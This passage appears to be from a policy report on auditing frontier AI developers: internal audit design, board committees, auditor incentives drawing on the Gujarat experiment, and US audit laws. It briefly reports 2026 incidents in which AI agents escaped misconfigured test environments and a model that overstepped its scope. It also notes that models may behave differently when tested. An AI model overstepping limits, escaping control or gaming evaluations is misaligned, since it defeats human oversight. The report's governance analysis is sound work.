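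For the release row, Gomez and colleagues suggest a cryptographic check. A computer calculates a short code from the tested file and another from the released file, and the codes match only if the files are identical. The check is easy to run and its result is hard to dispute, but it can't show whether the company's standards were high enough.

OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra shows why the bar needs to be in writing. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying within scope, where the model fell short, and avoiding "laziness", where it did better than earlier models. A company in that position might be tempted to accept more overstepping in return for a harder-working product. Writing down the limit before seeing the results makes this more difficult.

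The two-person rule for weights should stop a careless or dishonest employee, but probably not the most capable state hackers. The head of security should tell the board which attackers the control is meant to stop, because "our weights are secure" is too vague on its own.

The internal-use row applies to Anthropic's 2026 incidents, in which misconfigured test environments left a path to the internet open. An auditor who read only the approval forms would have missed the path, but a tester who tried to connect from inside those environments would probably have found it before a model did.

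OpenAI staff saw no need to stop the test after an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the Hugging Face attack. If they closed the alert themselves, that would have counted as a serious fault in the matrix's escalation row, because under the matrix the incident lead makes that decision. The lead might still have missed the danger, as OpenAI's incident response leaders did with the agents' messages, so staff should state plainly in each alert what the agents did and what they can now reach.

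### Running controls, overseeing risk and auditing both

Many companies divide this work using the Three Lines Model, which *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) applies to AI. The first line is the people who build and sell the product and run most of the controls. The second line is the risk, security and compliance specialists who help, monitor and challenge the first. The third line is internal audit, which gives the board an independent opinion of the other two.

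For a release, the engineers and the test team belong to the first line. The staff who set the pass marks and the reviewer who can refuse to sign off on the release belong to the second. Internal audit checks afterwards whether the reviewer had the right results, enough time and real freedom to refuse.

Internal auditors should not sign releases, even though they are independent and know the tests, because they would then have to audit their own approvals. The same problem arises when a safety engineer joins the audit team and examines a control they designed the year before. Gomez and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period for such moves.

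The model has critics, as Schuett acknowledges, and it works badly when companies don't clearly separate the responsibilities of each line. The first line remains ultimately responsible for managing the risk, so a head of research would be wrong to treat safety as the risk team's job.

Developers' published arrangements cover parts of this structure. Schuett, whose paper includes developments up to 2024, found no public sign that any frontier developer had an internal audit function, a chief risk officer or a risk committee of the board. OpenAI's Preparedness team dealt only with catastrophic risks, and a Google DeepMind council dealt mostly with the company's ethical principles. Anthropic had a team whose explicit task was to show how the company's methods for keeping models under control could fail. This task is similar to an auditor's, but the team tested technical methods, whereas internal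 audit would also check whether managers followed their own procedures.

### Designing the internal audit function

Schuett argued that frontier developers should have an internal audit function, and Gomez and colleagues examined how to set one up. None of them could study one in operation at a frontier developer. Schuett cites research from other industries linking internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but that link may exist because well-run companies are more likely to invest in auditors. The design advice below is therefore informed judgment, and the first companies to follow it should expect to revise it.

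#### Scope

Gomez and colleagues describe three layers of work (model, system and governance), none of which is enough by itself. Testing a model's behaviour does not protect its weights from theft. An audit of monitoring systems can show whether the company would notice a user getting round the model's refusals, but not how often users succeed. Governance can look sound on paper while the technical controls fail. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit agency Equifax, which had risk registers and incident policies but left known vulnerabilities unpatched before its 2017 breach. They find that covering all three layers costs the most but gives the most durable results, because work on one layer can reveal a failure in another.

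Schuett gives a more detailed list of reasons to distrust a company's model evaluations:

- The company may never have tested for the relevant ability.
- Results from a laboratory may not carry over to real use.
- The people running the tests often built the model and want to release it.
- A model might behave differently when it is being tested.

An internal auditor can investigate the first and third reasons with ordinary audit methods, such as comparing test plans with those of other companies and sitting in on meetings where staff interpret the results. The second and fourth need technical specialists.

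#### Staffing

A company can employ its own internal auditors, outsource the work, or share it between a small internal team and outside specialists. Gomez and colleagues rate the risks of each arrangement as follows.

| Risk | In-house | Shared | Outsourced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little independence or credibility | Medium | Low | Low |
| Gaps in expertise | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Leaks of sensitive information | Low | Medium | High |
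| High cost or inflexibility | Medium | Low | Medium |

Sharing the work rates best on everything except the risk of leaks. Gomez and colleagues favour it, with a head of audit inside the company who can call in specialists. But the ratings are their own judgments and seem generous on cost. Gomez and colleagues also warn that sharing makes coordination harder and can leave it unclear who must follow up a finding. A written agreement should assign that responsibility before the work starts.

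An outside firm can begin sooner than an in-house team, which may appeal to a young company. The British bank Monzo outsourced its internal audit in 2018, then moved to a shared arrangement, and had brought most of the work in-house by 2024. A frontier developer could follow the same path, but it would have to show sensitive material to outsiders when its own security was least mature.

Schuett expects a shortage of people who understand both AI and auditing. Companies could train auditors in AI or teach AI governance specialists to audit, and he recommends doing both. A mixed team also lowers the risk that auditors accept technical explanations they can't follow.

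#### Frequency

The head of audit has to decide how often to revise the audit plan and how often to examine each area. Professional standards require a new risk assessment at least once a year, and the accompanying guidance recommends a review every quarter. Gomez and colleagues treat an annual plan with regular updates as the minimum for a frontier developer, because an update costs much less than an audit.

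Across industries, companies usually audit high-risk areas every year, moderate ones every 12 to 24 months and low-risk ones every 24 to 36 months. Gomez and colleagues consider annual audits suitable for governance and stable systems. They would audit every three or six months only in areas that change fast or have just had a serious incident, because each audit also takes time from safety staff and engineers. Their sample plan allots 100 days each to audits of hacking tests and safety filters and 80 days to an audit of incident response. The three audits total 280 days, which is more than one person works in a year.

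When something unexpected comes up, auditors can do a rapid review in six to eight weeks, which gives limited assurance. Major releases come about every 110 days, so a rapid review that starts at one launch should finish well before the next. Automated checks can run continuously and take less of engineers' time, but they are expensive to build, and the software that runs them also needs to be audited.

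#### Access

Internal auditors normally have a right to see everything. At a frontier developer, that could include model weights and methods for getting round safeguards, so full access creates a risk of its own. Gomez and colleagues divide the information into four kinds:

- Structural information, such as organisation charts and board minutes, carries little security risk, and they see no good reason to restrict it.
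- Procedural information, such as system documents and test methods, shows how controls are supposed to work. METR reviewed OpenAI's methods for testing its gpt-oss-120b model and recommended improvements without handling the weights.
- Operational information, such as interviews and incident records, shows whether staff follow the procedures. Gomez and colleagues cite Boeing's 737 MAX, where written procedures existed but audits found that staff had systematically failed to follow them.
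- Technical information, such as weights, logs and full test results, is the most sensitive and the most useful for checking models and systems.

Companies can limit the danger without refusing access. OpenAI let Apollo Research inspect the hidden reasoning of two models for a fixed period and at a capped rate. For the most sensitive material, an auditor can work in an environment with no outside connection and no way to copy files. Secrecy is a weaker excuse for excluding internal auditors than for excluding outside firms, because internal auditors already work within the company's security systems. If managers still refuse, the auditors should tell the board that they can give only limited assurance and explain why.

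#### Objections

Internal audit slows a company down. OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4 and improving its safety before release. Schuett thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in the risk assessment, perhaps delaying the launch by weeks or months. He argues that such a delay can also benefit the company, since a rushed product may damage its reputation. This is true for some launches, but a company in a close race may still see no benefit in the delay.

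Executives can also influence internal auditors informally. Schuett says that external auditors help counter this. The board can help too by controlling the audit head's appointment, pay and dismissal.

### The board committee

The White House Accord calls for an independent board committee but, as the National Law Review notes, does not prescribe how it should operate. Companies therefore have to decide who sits on it and what powers it has.

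#### Who may sit on it

A safety committee could start from the rules for US audit committees, whose members cannot be executives of the company or take consulting fees from it. It should probably also exclude anyone whose pay depends on launch dates. Large shareholdings create a similar but milder conflict of interest.

At Anthropic, the committee's independence depends partly on the company's unusual voting structure. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its planned stock market listing, the Long-Term Benefit Trust will elect a majority of the directors, and its trustees have no financial interest in the company. A company owned by the co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that the founders and employees can together overrule the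 trust. If he is right, the directors' independence ultimately depends on people who work at Anthropic.

In October, the safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board consisted of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Because of the trust's power, Anthropic is exempt from the usual stock exchange rule on independent nominating committees, and it has put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee. The exemption does not cover the audit committee, which oversees the accounts. No stock exchange rule requires a safety committee, so Anthropic largely decides how independent its safety committee is.

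Neither member of Anthropic's committee comes from AI research. The head of a drug company will know about high-stakes approvals, but the committee also needs technical advice from someone who does not report to the executives. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee in September. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He had worked at OpenAI until 2021, and this difficulty is common because many of the people best able to question a developer have worked for one.

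#### Whether it can stop a release

A committee can have the power to advise on a release, veto it or approve it in advance. A veto lets a release go ahead unless the committee acts, so managers could launch before the committee next meets. Requiring approval would make them wait for its decision.

OpenAI's committee has formal power to halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it, under the terms on which Delaware and California allowed the company to restructure in 2025. This power is useful only if the committee learns of a problem in time and is willing to act. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that investors test whether the authority to pause a release at Anthropic would survive a missed revenue target. Internal auditors at any developer could look for evidence of this by checking what happened to past objections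 when a launch was behind schedule.

#### Dependence on management for information

Outside directors work part-time and learn most of what they know about the company from executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. Schuett describes internal audit as a remedy for this problem. The chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of audit reports on how reliable that assessment is.

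OpenAI's crisis in November 2023 shows how serious the problem can become when a board lacks information it can trust. The directors who dismissed Sam Altman reportedly believed that he had withheld important information and lied to them. Staff and the public objected, Altman returned, and several directors resigned. Schuett cautions that many details are not public and that nobody can tell whether internal audit would have changed the outcome. Still, a board with its own source of information would not have had to rely only on its impression of the chief executive.

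According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the board committee is to receive reports from the teams running the controls as well as from internal and external auditors. This lets directors compare accounts. Suppose management reports that a model passed all fourteen safety tests. The test team reports that the model failed two at first and passed them on a second attempt, and internal audit finds that someone lowered the pass mark in between. Management's statement was accurate, but directors who saw only that statement would have approved the release without knowing about the lower pass mark.

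The committee should therefore meet the head of audit without executives present, have the right to see original documents, and have a budget for its own experts. More reports won't necessarily help, though. Schuett warns of "assurance fatigue" when a board gets many uncoordinated reports, and the board may miss a serious fault described deep in one of them.

### Signs that a control is failing

Controls often weaken while the paperwork stays in order. Staff under pressure to launch take a shortcut, nothing bad happens, and the shortcut becomes normal. Internal auditors and directors can look for several signs of this before an incident occurs.

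Approvals dated after the release are the easiest to find. If a model was released on 14 March and the reviewer signed on 16 March, the reviewer may have approved it by phone during a system failure. But the release system should have blocked the release without a signature, so its design is faulty even if the explanation is innocent. The auditors should find out who can bypass the system and whether anyone else has done so.

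Repeated exceptions are harder to spot because each one may follow the rules. Suppose a company released ten models and an authorised executive overrode the reviewer on six of them, giving a written reason each time. A simple compliance check would find no breach, even though the reviewer's refusal no longer prevents a release. Auditors should report this pattern to the board, along with whether "temporary" exceptions ever expire. Gomez and colleagues also suggest looking for documented cases in which the safety framework stopped or changed a decision. A young company may have none, but their absence after dozens of releases would suggest that the framework has little influence.

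Auditors should be especially suspicious when a developer changes a threshold after seeing the results. The developer may have a good reason, as when models became too capable for Anthropic's quick biology tests. To separate good reasons from convenient ones, auditors can compare the threshold's edit history with the date staff first saw the results. A sensible rule would apply the new threshold only from the next model onwards. If the developer can't wait, it should show the board the result under both the old and new thresholds.

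Another warning sign is an audit team that answers to the head of product. The organisation chart will usually show this, but sometimes the auditors report to the board on paper while the product head sets their bonuses or edits their drafts. Directors can ask for the first drafts of a few audit reports and compare them with the final versions. If findings regularly change from "serious" to "minor" without new evidence, someone is probably influencing the auditors.

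## Choosing an independent auditor and deciding who pays

An external auditor has a reason to soften a finding if the developer it audits decides whether to hire it again next year, much as an internal auditor does if their bonus depends on the head of product.

### When the client chooses its auditor

Suppose an auditor earns a profit of $1 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for another five years. If a harsh report makes the developer 40 percentage points more likely to end the contract, honesty costs the auditor about $2 million on average. If a softened report has only a 5% chance of coming to light, the penalty for softening it would have to exceed $40 million before honesty became the better choice. If the chance of discovery were 20%, a penalty of just over $10 million would be enough. (All these numbers are invented.)

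An auditor paid by the developer can favour it without taking a bribe, by interviewing fewer people, accepting a doubtful explanation for an override, or grading a serious fault as minor. A developer can also ask several auditors how they would treat overrides and hire the most lenient, which gives auditors a reason to build a reputation for leniency. A ban on paying for favourable results doesn't prevent this, because after an unfavourable audit the developer can pay the agreed fee in full and hire someone else next time.

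### The Gujarat experiment

In a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested what happens when industrial plants no longer choose or pay their auditors (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They worked with the state's pollution regulator, which had relied on private auditors since 1996. Under the existing system, each plant hired and paid a firm to visit three times a year, measure its pollution and send the readings to the regulator.

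The old system had strict formal rules. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while doing the work properly at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

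The study covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose 233 of them at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
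3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To measure honesty under the old system, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the plants still using it. At these plants, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false figures were just below that limit. These false reports were 23 percentage points less common under the new system, a fall of about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from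 hiring more honest auditors.

The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audit visits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new system. If pollution levels follow a bell curve, that would move a typical plant from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. Honest reporting would have had less effect on pollution if the regulator had ignored it.

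Every plant in the new system got all four changes, so the experiment can't show how much any one of them contributed. Testing every combination would have split the plants into 16 groups of about 30, probably too few plants per group for clear results. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. A higher fee achieves little if a plant can still pay the auditor secretly and nobody repeats the readings. Repeating readings is a weak deterrent if plants can still reward lenient auditors with more work. Random assignment of auditors won't help if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements. The researchers also found some evidence that the accuracy bonus helped on its own, but this evidence is less reliable because it didn't come from the experiment's randomization.

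The researchers raised the money for the central fund themselves, so the experiment did not test how plants would react to a compulsory levy. The new system also did not increase the share of plants that submitted audits. About 70% did so in both years, compared with 74% in the first year and 64% in the second under the old system.

### What changes when the client is an AI developer

The re-checks worked because a second team could measure the same pollutant in the same place. Parts of an AI audit are just as easy to repeat. A second auditor can compare the tested file with the released one, or rerun a biological test on a stored copy of the model. The stored copy is easier to re-check than a factory's waste water because it doesn't change from day to day. But a second auditor can't re-measure whether a reviewer felt free to refuse a release, and two competent auditors may honestly disagree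 about it. An accuracy bonus on that question would reward auditors for guessing the second auditor's opinion.

AI also has far fewer companies to audit and fewer qualified auditors. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms shared the work in the first year. A frontier AI law might cover half a dozen developers, with two or three auditors qualified to examine them. Each developer would provide a large part of an auditor's income, and choosing at random between two firms would do little to make the choice unpredictable.

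A flat fee suits work that varies little, such as three visits to take standard samples. The amount of work in an AI audit depends on what the auditor finds, so under a flat fee the auditor makes a larger profit by stopping early. A law could reduce this problem by setting a minimum scope and requiring extra pay when the auditor shows a regulator why it needs more time.

An AI auditor may also see material that would be very valuable to a rival, so a developer could have a good reason to refuse an assigned auditor, for instance if the auditor's owners had invested in a competitor. The rules should let a developer object once, with written reasons, and have a regulator decide.

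The 80% improvement is not a reliable estimate for AI audits. Duflo and colleagues limit their findings to the setting they studied, where some auditors were apparently inventing readings. A large audit firm in the United States is more likely to narrow its questions or soften its wording, which is harder to detect. The comparison of the same audit firms under two systems is more relevant to AI, since it shows that an auditor's honesty can depend heavily on who hires it and whether anyone checks its work.

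### Other ways to choose and pay

#### A common fund

A regulator can collect a levy from all developers and pay the auditors itself. If five audits a year cost $5 million each, the levy must raise $25 million a year. If the levy is based on revenue, a developer that earns 0.6% of the developers' combined revenue would pay $150,000 instead of $5 million. This would address much of the complaint that fixed audit costs favour the market leaders.

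Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework suggests government or pooled funding, so that evaluators can remain "financially independent of any given developer", according to the California Assembly privacy committee's July 2026 analysis of SB 813. Anthropic has an interest in this question because it would be audited itself. If developers control the pooled budget, auditors will still depend on the industry as a whole, so the law should set the levy. A fund does little good if each developer still picks its own auditor, because an auditor that writes a harsh report can lose the work.

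#### Assignment by a regulator or by lot

A regulator that picks the auditor can match the auditor's skills to the developer, for example by sending computer security specialists to a company that has just had a security breach. But the regulator may favour firms it knows, and auditors may hesitate to criticise an official who hands out their contracts. A lottery is much harder to influence, but it ignores skill. It is probably best for the regulator to list qualified auditors for each audit and then choose one at random.

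#### Compulsory rotation

Rotation requires a developer to change its auditor after a fixed number of years. In the invented example, an auditor one year into a three-year term has $2 million of future profit at stake instead of $5 million, so a harsh report costs it $800,000 on average instead of $2 million. A harsh report in the final year costs the auditor nothing, unless it hopes to be rehired later. The auditor also knows that a successor will soon look through the same records.

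There is little evidence that rotating auditors works. Gujarat's three-year limit applied to all the plants in the study, yet false reports were still common under the old system, although it is unclear how strictly anyone enforced the limit. When the US Congress considered the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission spoke in favour of rotating audit firms. Congress instead let companies keep the same firm, as long as the lead partner and the partner who reviews the audit change every five years. Each new auditor would need months to learn an AI developer's systems, and after two or three changes the developer might run out of qualified firms.

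#### Government auditors

Government auditors don't depend on the developer for their fees and can read classified material. But they may work for politicians who want a national company to launch first, and a government salary will rarely match a developer's offer. Governments could instead repeat only part of each private audit, a role like that of the engineering colleges in Gujarat. This would require far fewer experts than carrying out every audit.

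If a drafter can't get the full package, the best two measures to keep seem to be having someone other than the developer assign the auditor and having some of the audit work repeated. This is a judgment based on the reasoning of Duflo and colleagues, whose experiment did not test these two measures without the others. Repeat checks would be easier to add to existing laws, but on their own they would leave developers free to seek out a lenient auditor.

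### What the laws and bills require

The American rules all leave the choice of auditor to the developer. They rely mainly on banning conflicts of interest, and some also restrict who may do the work.

| Law or bill | Who chooses and pays | Independence rules | Control over auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | No financial interest in each other; no pay that depends on the result | No licence or register |
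| California AB 1405 | Left to the client and auditor | No conflicting interests; no auditing one's own work; a 12-month gap for former staff | Compulsory register from January 2029 |
| California SB 813 | Developer, if it wants an audit | Criteria due by May 2027; yearly report on relevant funding | Voluntary state credential |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Developer | Same as Illinois | No licence |
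| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Developer chooses a licensed organization | Independence from the AI industry | Federal licence that officials can revoke |

#### Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's text requires an auditor to have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety. An accounting firm could perhaps meet this test by bringing in a few specialists. The auditor must list everyone who worked on the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest and explain how it manages them. But no official has to approve the developer's choice of auditor, and the developer can change auditors whenever it dislikes a report.

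The law does not define "financial interest". Shares clearly count, but a consulting contract is harder to classify. A broad reading would forbid the contract, but the audit fee is also a financial tie, and the law expressly allows the fee. Sarbanes-Oxley lists other services that an auditor may not sell to a company it audits, and a similar list for AI auditors would settle which contracts are allowed.

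Suppose a developer hires a new firm for its 2029 audit because the 2028 auditor criticised its overrides. The developer appears to have complied because it paid the 2028 fee in full, but every auditor in the market now knows why it switched. Illinois could discourage such switches by requiring developers to publish their reasons for changing auditors and letting the departing auditor respond.

#### California

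Governor Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813 on 9 September 2026. Neither law requires developers to get an audit. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, from 1 January 2029 AB 1405 will prohibit anyone in California from selling or conducting a covered AI audit without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. The law covers audits of the internal controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law.

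To register, an auditor supplies its contact details, its certifications, the laws it audits against and a description of its procedures. Nothing in the summary suggests that the state will test an auditor's skill. The rules of conduct are stricter. An auditor may not accept a job if a financial, business or employment interest would reasonably be expected to affect its judgment, and it must keep its reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. The agency can investigate violations, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case for enforcement.

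Illinois audits begin a year before California requires auditors to register. An auditor that examines a San Francisco developer for Illinois in 2028 won't need to register in California, but may have to in 2029, because it will probably review many of the same controls that California's SB 53 requires.

SB 813 lets auditors apply for the higher status of independent verification organization by showing expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing methods to measure them. The credential has commercial value because a court may consider an audit under the law when someone sues over harm from a model, although the audit is "not conclusive". This gives developers a reason to pay for an audit that no law requires, but it may also lead them to choose whichever credentialed auditor scrutinizes them least.

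On 18 September, Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which requires the agency to publish criteria for verification organizations by 1 May 2027 and to complete its work on the auditor register by 1 December 2027. According to Mondaq, some steps are now due about a year earlier than the laws required. The order should give Illinois auditors time to register voluntarily before their first audits, but it does not change the 2029 date.

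The order also asked the agency for advice, by 16 November 2026, on further measures. One option would place verification organizations permanently in large developers' offices to carry out periodic audits. These auditors would see more than occasional visitors would, but after years of working alongside a developer's staff they may become less willing to criticize the developer. Another option would extend the definition of a critical safety incident to cover the kind of loss of control seen in 2026.

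#### The FRONTIER Act

For large developers, the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives copies the Illinois independence clause almost word for word. The rules are stricter for the licensed organizations that would assess very large developers. An applicant for a licence must show that it is independent of the AI industry and disclose its funding. Subcontractors must meet the same conflict-of-interest rules, and the licensed organization remains responsible for their work.

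The organization would send each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't ask for changes before an official saw it. The department could revoke the organization's licence if models it had verified had inadequate protection. The organization would keep its licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, but the developer had failed to act. This would give auditors a strong reason to report problems, but also a reason to protect themselves with very long lists of recommendations.

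The bill would shield licensed organizations from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. Victims could sue only over death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, one disaster could bankrupt an auditor, and insurers might refuse to cover any of them. But the shield would remove most of the fear of being sued for careless work. The main remaining deterrent would be the threat of losing the licence, which is weak if there are only two auditors and officials need both. A cap on damages might keep auditors in business while leaving them liable for ordinary negligence.

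### Who could do the work

*AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher, 2026) divides the outsiders who might vouch for AI companies into established auditors, new entrants and publicly accredited bodies. The large accounting firms, which belong to the first group, know how to test controls, keep evidence and review one another's work, but few of their staff could judge whether a biological test draws out a model's real ability. They also do business with the companies they might audit. For example, PwC agreed in 2024 to resell OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise, and Illinois might well treat that arrangement as a financial interest.

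Specialist evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and Irregular, by contrast, understand the models but have less experience of auditing a company's governance. Some would also have a conflict of interest because of their past work. Irregular ran the test environments involved in several of the 2026 break-ins, so if it audited a developer's controls over hacking tests, it might be judging its own setup. California's AB 1405 forbids auditors from reviewing their own work in this way, but the Illinois law does not expressly ban it.

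Companies that sell AI audits want to expand. One of them, BABL AI, supported the 2025 version of AB 1405, and its chief executive, Shea Brown, testified at a hearing. Brown praised the bill for setting clear criteria for independence and professional conduct. The company would also benefit commercially from a law that officially recognizes its profession.

Industry groups have cited the shortage of auditors to argue against audit laws. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and two other associations called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent" in a letter opposing an earlier version of AB 1405. These associations had a financial interest, since their members would pay for the audits, but *Going pro?*, by the independent researchers Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025), also described AI assurance as a field that was only emerging.

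The shortage of qualified auditors is probably smaller than it sounds, at least for frontier developers. If an audit took ten specialists half a year, yearly audits of six developers would occupy 30 people full-time. Those people would be hard to find, because they would need to understand both frontier models and auditing, own no shares in the client, and not have worked there recently. Audit firms are unlikely to train such people until they know that developers will have to hire them. This is an argument for the Illinois approach of passing the requirement first and starting the audits later, since a start date two years away gives firms a reason to begin training.

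#### Moving between developers and auditors

Many of the people who could audit a developer used to work for one. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports that Miles Brundage was a senior policy researcher at OpenAI before he founded AVERI, a nonprofit that campaigns for outside audits and works on standards for them. Former employees know where a company might hide a problem, but they may also have friends on the team under review or still own shares in the company.

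California's 12-month rule addresses part of this problem. Someone who ran OpenAI's biological tests until March 2029 could not audit those tests before March 2030. The rule applies to the person's former responsibilities, so someone who worked in another department might be able to audit the tests sooner. Illinois has no waiting period, but the auditor must disclose personal conflicts.

An auditor earning $250,000 a year may be reluctant to upset a developer that could soon offer them a job at three times the salary. Sarbanes-Oxley generally bars a firm from auditing a listed company for a year if a member of the audit team has become the company's chief executive or a senior finance officer. A similar rule for AI developers could also cover heads of safety and security. The ban should probably remain short, since one lasting several years would drive away some of the few people who can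 do the work.

### Overseeing the auditors

An AI equivalent of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board could read a sample of auditors' working papers, repeat some of their tests, compare how different auditors treat the same kind of fault, and ask why a developer switched auditors.

With only six audits a year, re-checking 20% of them would mean repeating about one whole audit, so it would be better to repeat some tests from each. Suppose an audit contains 50 repeatable tests, and the auditor has misreported five of them. An overseer who repeats ten at random has about a 69% chance of choosing at least one of the five. If the auditor has misreported only one, the chance falls to 20%, so the overseer should always repeat the most important tests and pick the rest at random.

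The FRONTIER Act has a similar provision. The Commerce Department could order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, according to the text from the U.S. House of Representatives. But officials would choose when to use that power, so unlike in Gujarat, auditors could not expect a regular chance of a re-check. The bill would also require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on the number of licensed organizations, their capacity and their independence from the industry.

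California's agency can act against an auditor that breaks the rules, but the Mondaq summary mentions no routine inspections. An agency that waits for complaints is unlikely to hear about a lenient audit, because neither the auditor nor its client has any reason to complain.

### Whether credentials could protect incumbents

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the officials or rules meant to restrain it. A credential for auditors could be captured in several ways. The government needs technical advice to write the criteria, and many of the best-informed people work for developers or existing auditors. Developers could argue for criteria that suit the auditors they already know, and those auditors could argue for expensive requirements that keep out new competitors.

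An earlier version of SB 813 proposed a seven-member commission to write standards for AI audits, with two seats reserved for businesses that develop or use AI and one for civil society. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the advocacy group Encode feared that one branch of government would have too much influence over appointments. The Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not have enough expertise to set standards for so many industries. The executive order assigns the Government Operations Agency to write the criteria for verification organizations, but the agency will still need outside advice.

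AB 1405 may also give established accounting firms an advantage, because it treats licensed accountants in good standing as already meeting some of its independence and reporting requirements. This avoids duplicate regulation, since a state board already oversees accountants. But an accounting licence is not evidence that its holder can judge whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon.

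The Center for Democracy and Technology's September 2026 paper on third-party assessment argues that reliable evaluations are hard to build. If that is right, a government credential for auditors may suggest more certainty than the science supports. Officials could also approve one method too early and make it harder for someone with a better one to compete. A developer with a clean report from a credentialed auditor could point to the state's approval even if the underlying tests were weak.

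Supporters reply that developers would otherwise judge themselves. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said companies could not "simply grade [their] own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that government can't keep up with the technology alone and that public accountability needs private technical skill. Fathom sponsored SB 813, so it has a stake in the idea's success. Fathom also presents growing support from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as a good sign. That support makes audits easier to enact, but it is weak evidence that they will be demanding, since companies may prefer an outside check that they choose and pay for to a stricter one run by the government.

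Some safeguards against capture look useful. Verification organizations in California must report each year on their methods and on funding that could affect their independence. The FRONTIER Act would let a small specialist without a licence contribute to an assessment under a licensed organization that takes responsibility for the work. The Act's yearly market report would also cover barriers to entry, so Congress would at least learn if two firms controlled the field.

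These safeguards would work better if independent researchers without a credential could still test models and publish their findings. Lawmakers can require a licence for the audit reports that satisfy the law without restricting who may criticise a developer or its auditor.

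## Carrying out the external audit

An external auditor has to reach a conclusion about a year of work that it mostly did not see. It first agrees the scope with the developer and gets access. It then checks whether the controls are well designed and whether staff used them, tests the models where necessary, and forms its conclusion.

### Agreeing the scope

The scope sets out which requirements the auditor will check, for which models and over what period. In the Illinois General Assembly's text of the law, the audit covers only one section, which deals with the framework, the release reports and the summaries of internal use. The duty to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours is in a different section, so the auditor need not check whether the developer filed its reports. The auditor can still test how the developer identifies incidents, but drafters elsewhere would do better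 to include incident reporting in the audit.

The list of models needs just as much care. Brundage and colleagues point out that a developer has many models, including smaller and faster ones, unfinished ones, and versions for a single customer that may have different safeguards. For the imaginary company with the release rule, the auditor could ask for every model the company released or used internally in 2028. The contract should also let the auditor widen the scope if they find something unexpected. Before seeing any results, the auditor should write down what would count as a failure, so that nobody can change the criteria afterwards.

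### Securing access

Illinois gives the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for its work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. But the developer may impose security rules to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It can make the auditor read documents on the developer's premises, restrict note-taking, and forbid the auditor from copying, keeping or removing anything.

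The clause covers materials but does not mention interviews or the right to run a model. An auditor could argue that it needs both because it must assess whether the senior staff responsible for the controls have real authority. A reluctant developer could dispute this, and nobody is designated to settle the dispute. The security rules could also leave the auditor unable to support its own report. From 2029, California will require registered auditors to keep their supporting documents for ten years, which is difficult if the developer won't let them take any away. One solution is to lock the working papers in a room at the developer's office while the auditor keeps a cryptographic hash of each file, which would reveal any later change.

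Documents are also of limited use to auditors without people to explain them. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies. He said that an auditor with a million documents is as helpless as one with none, and that auditors "need access to people, primarily".

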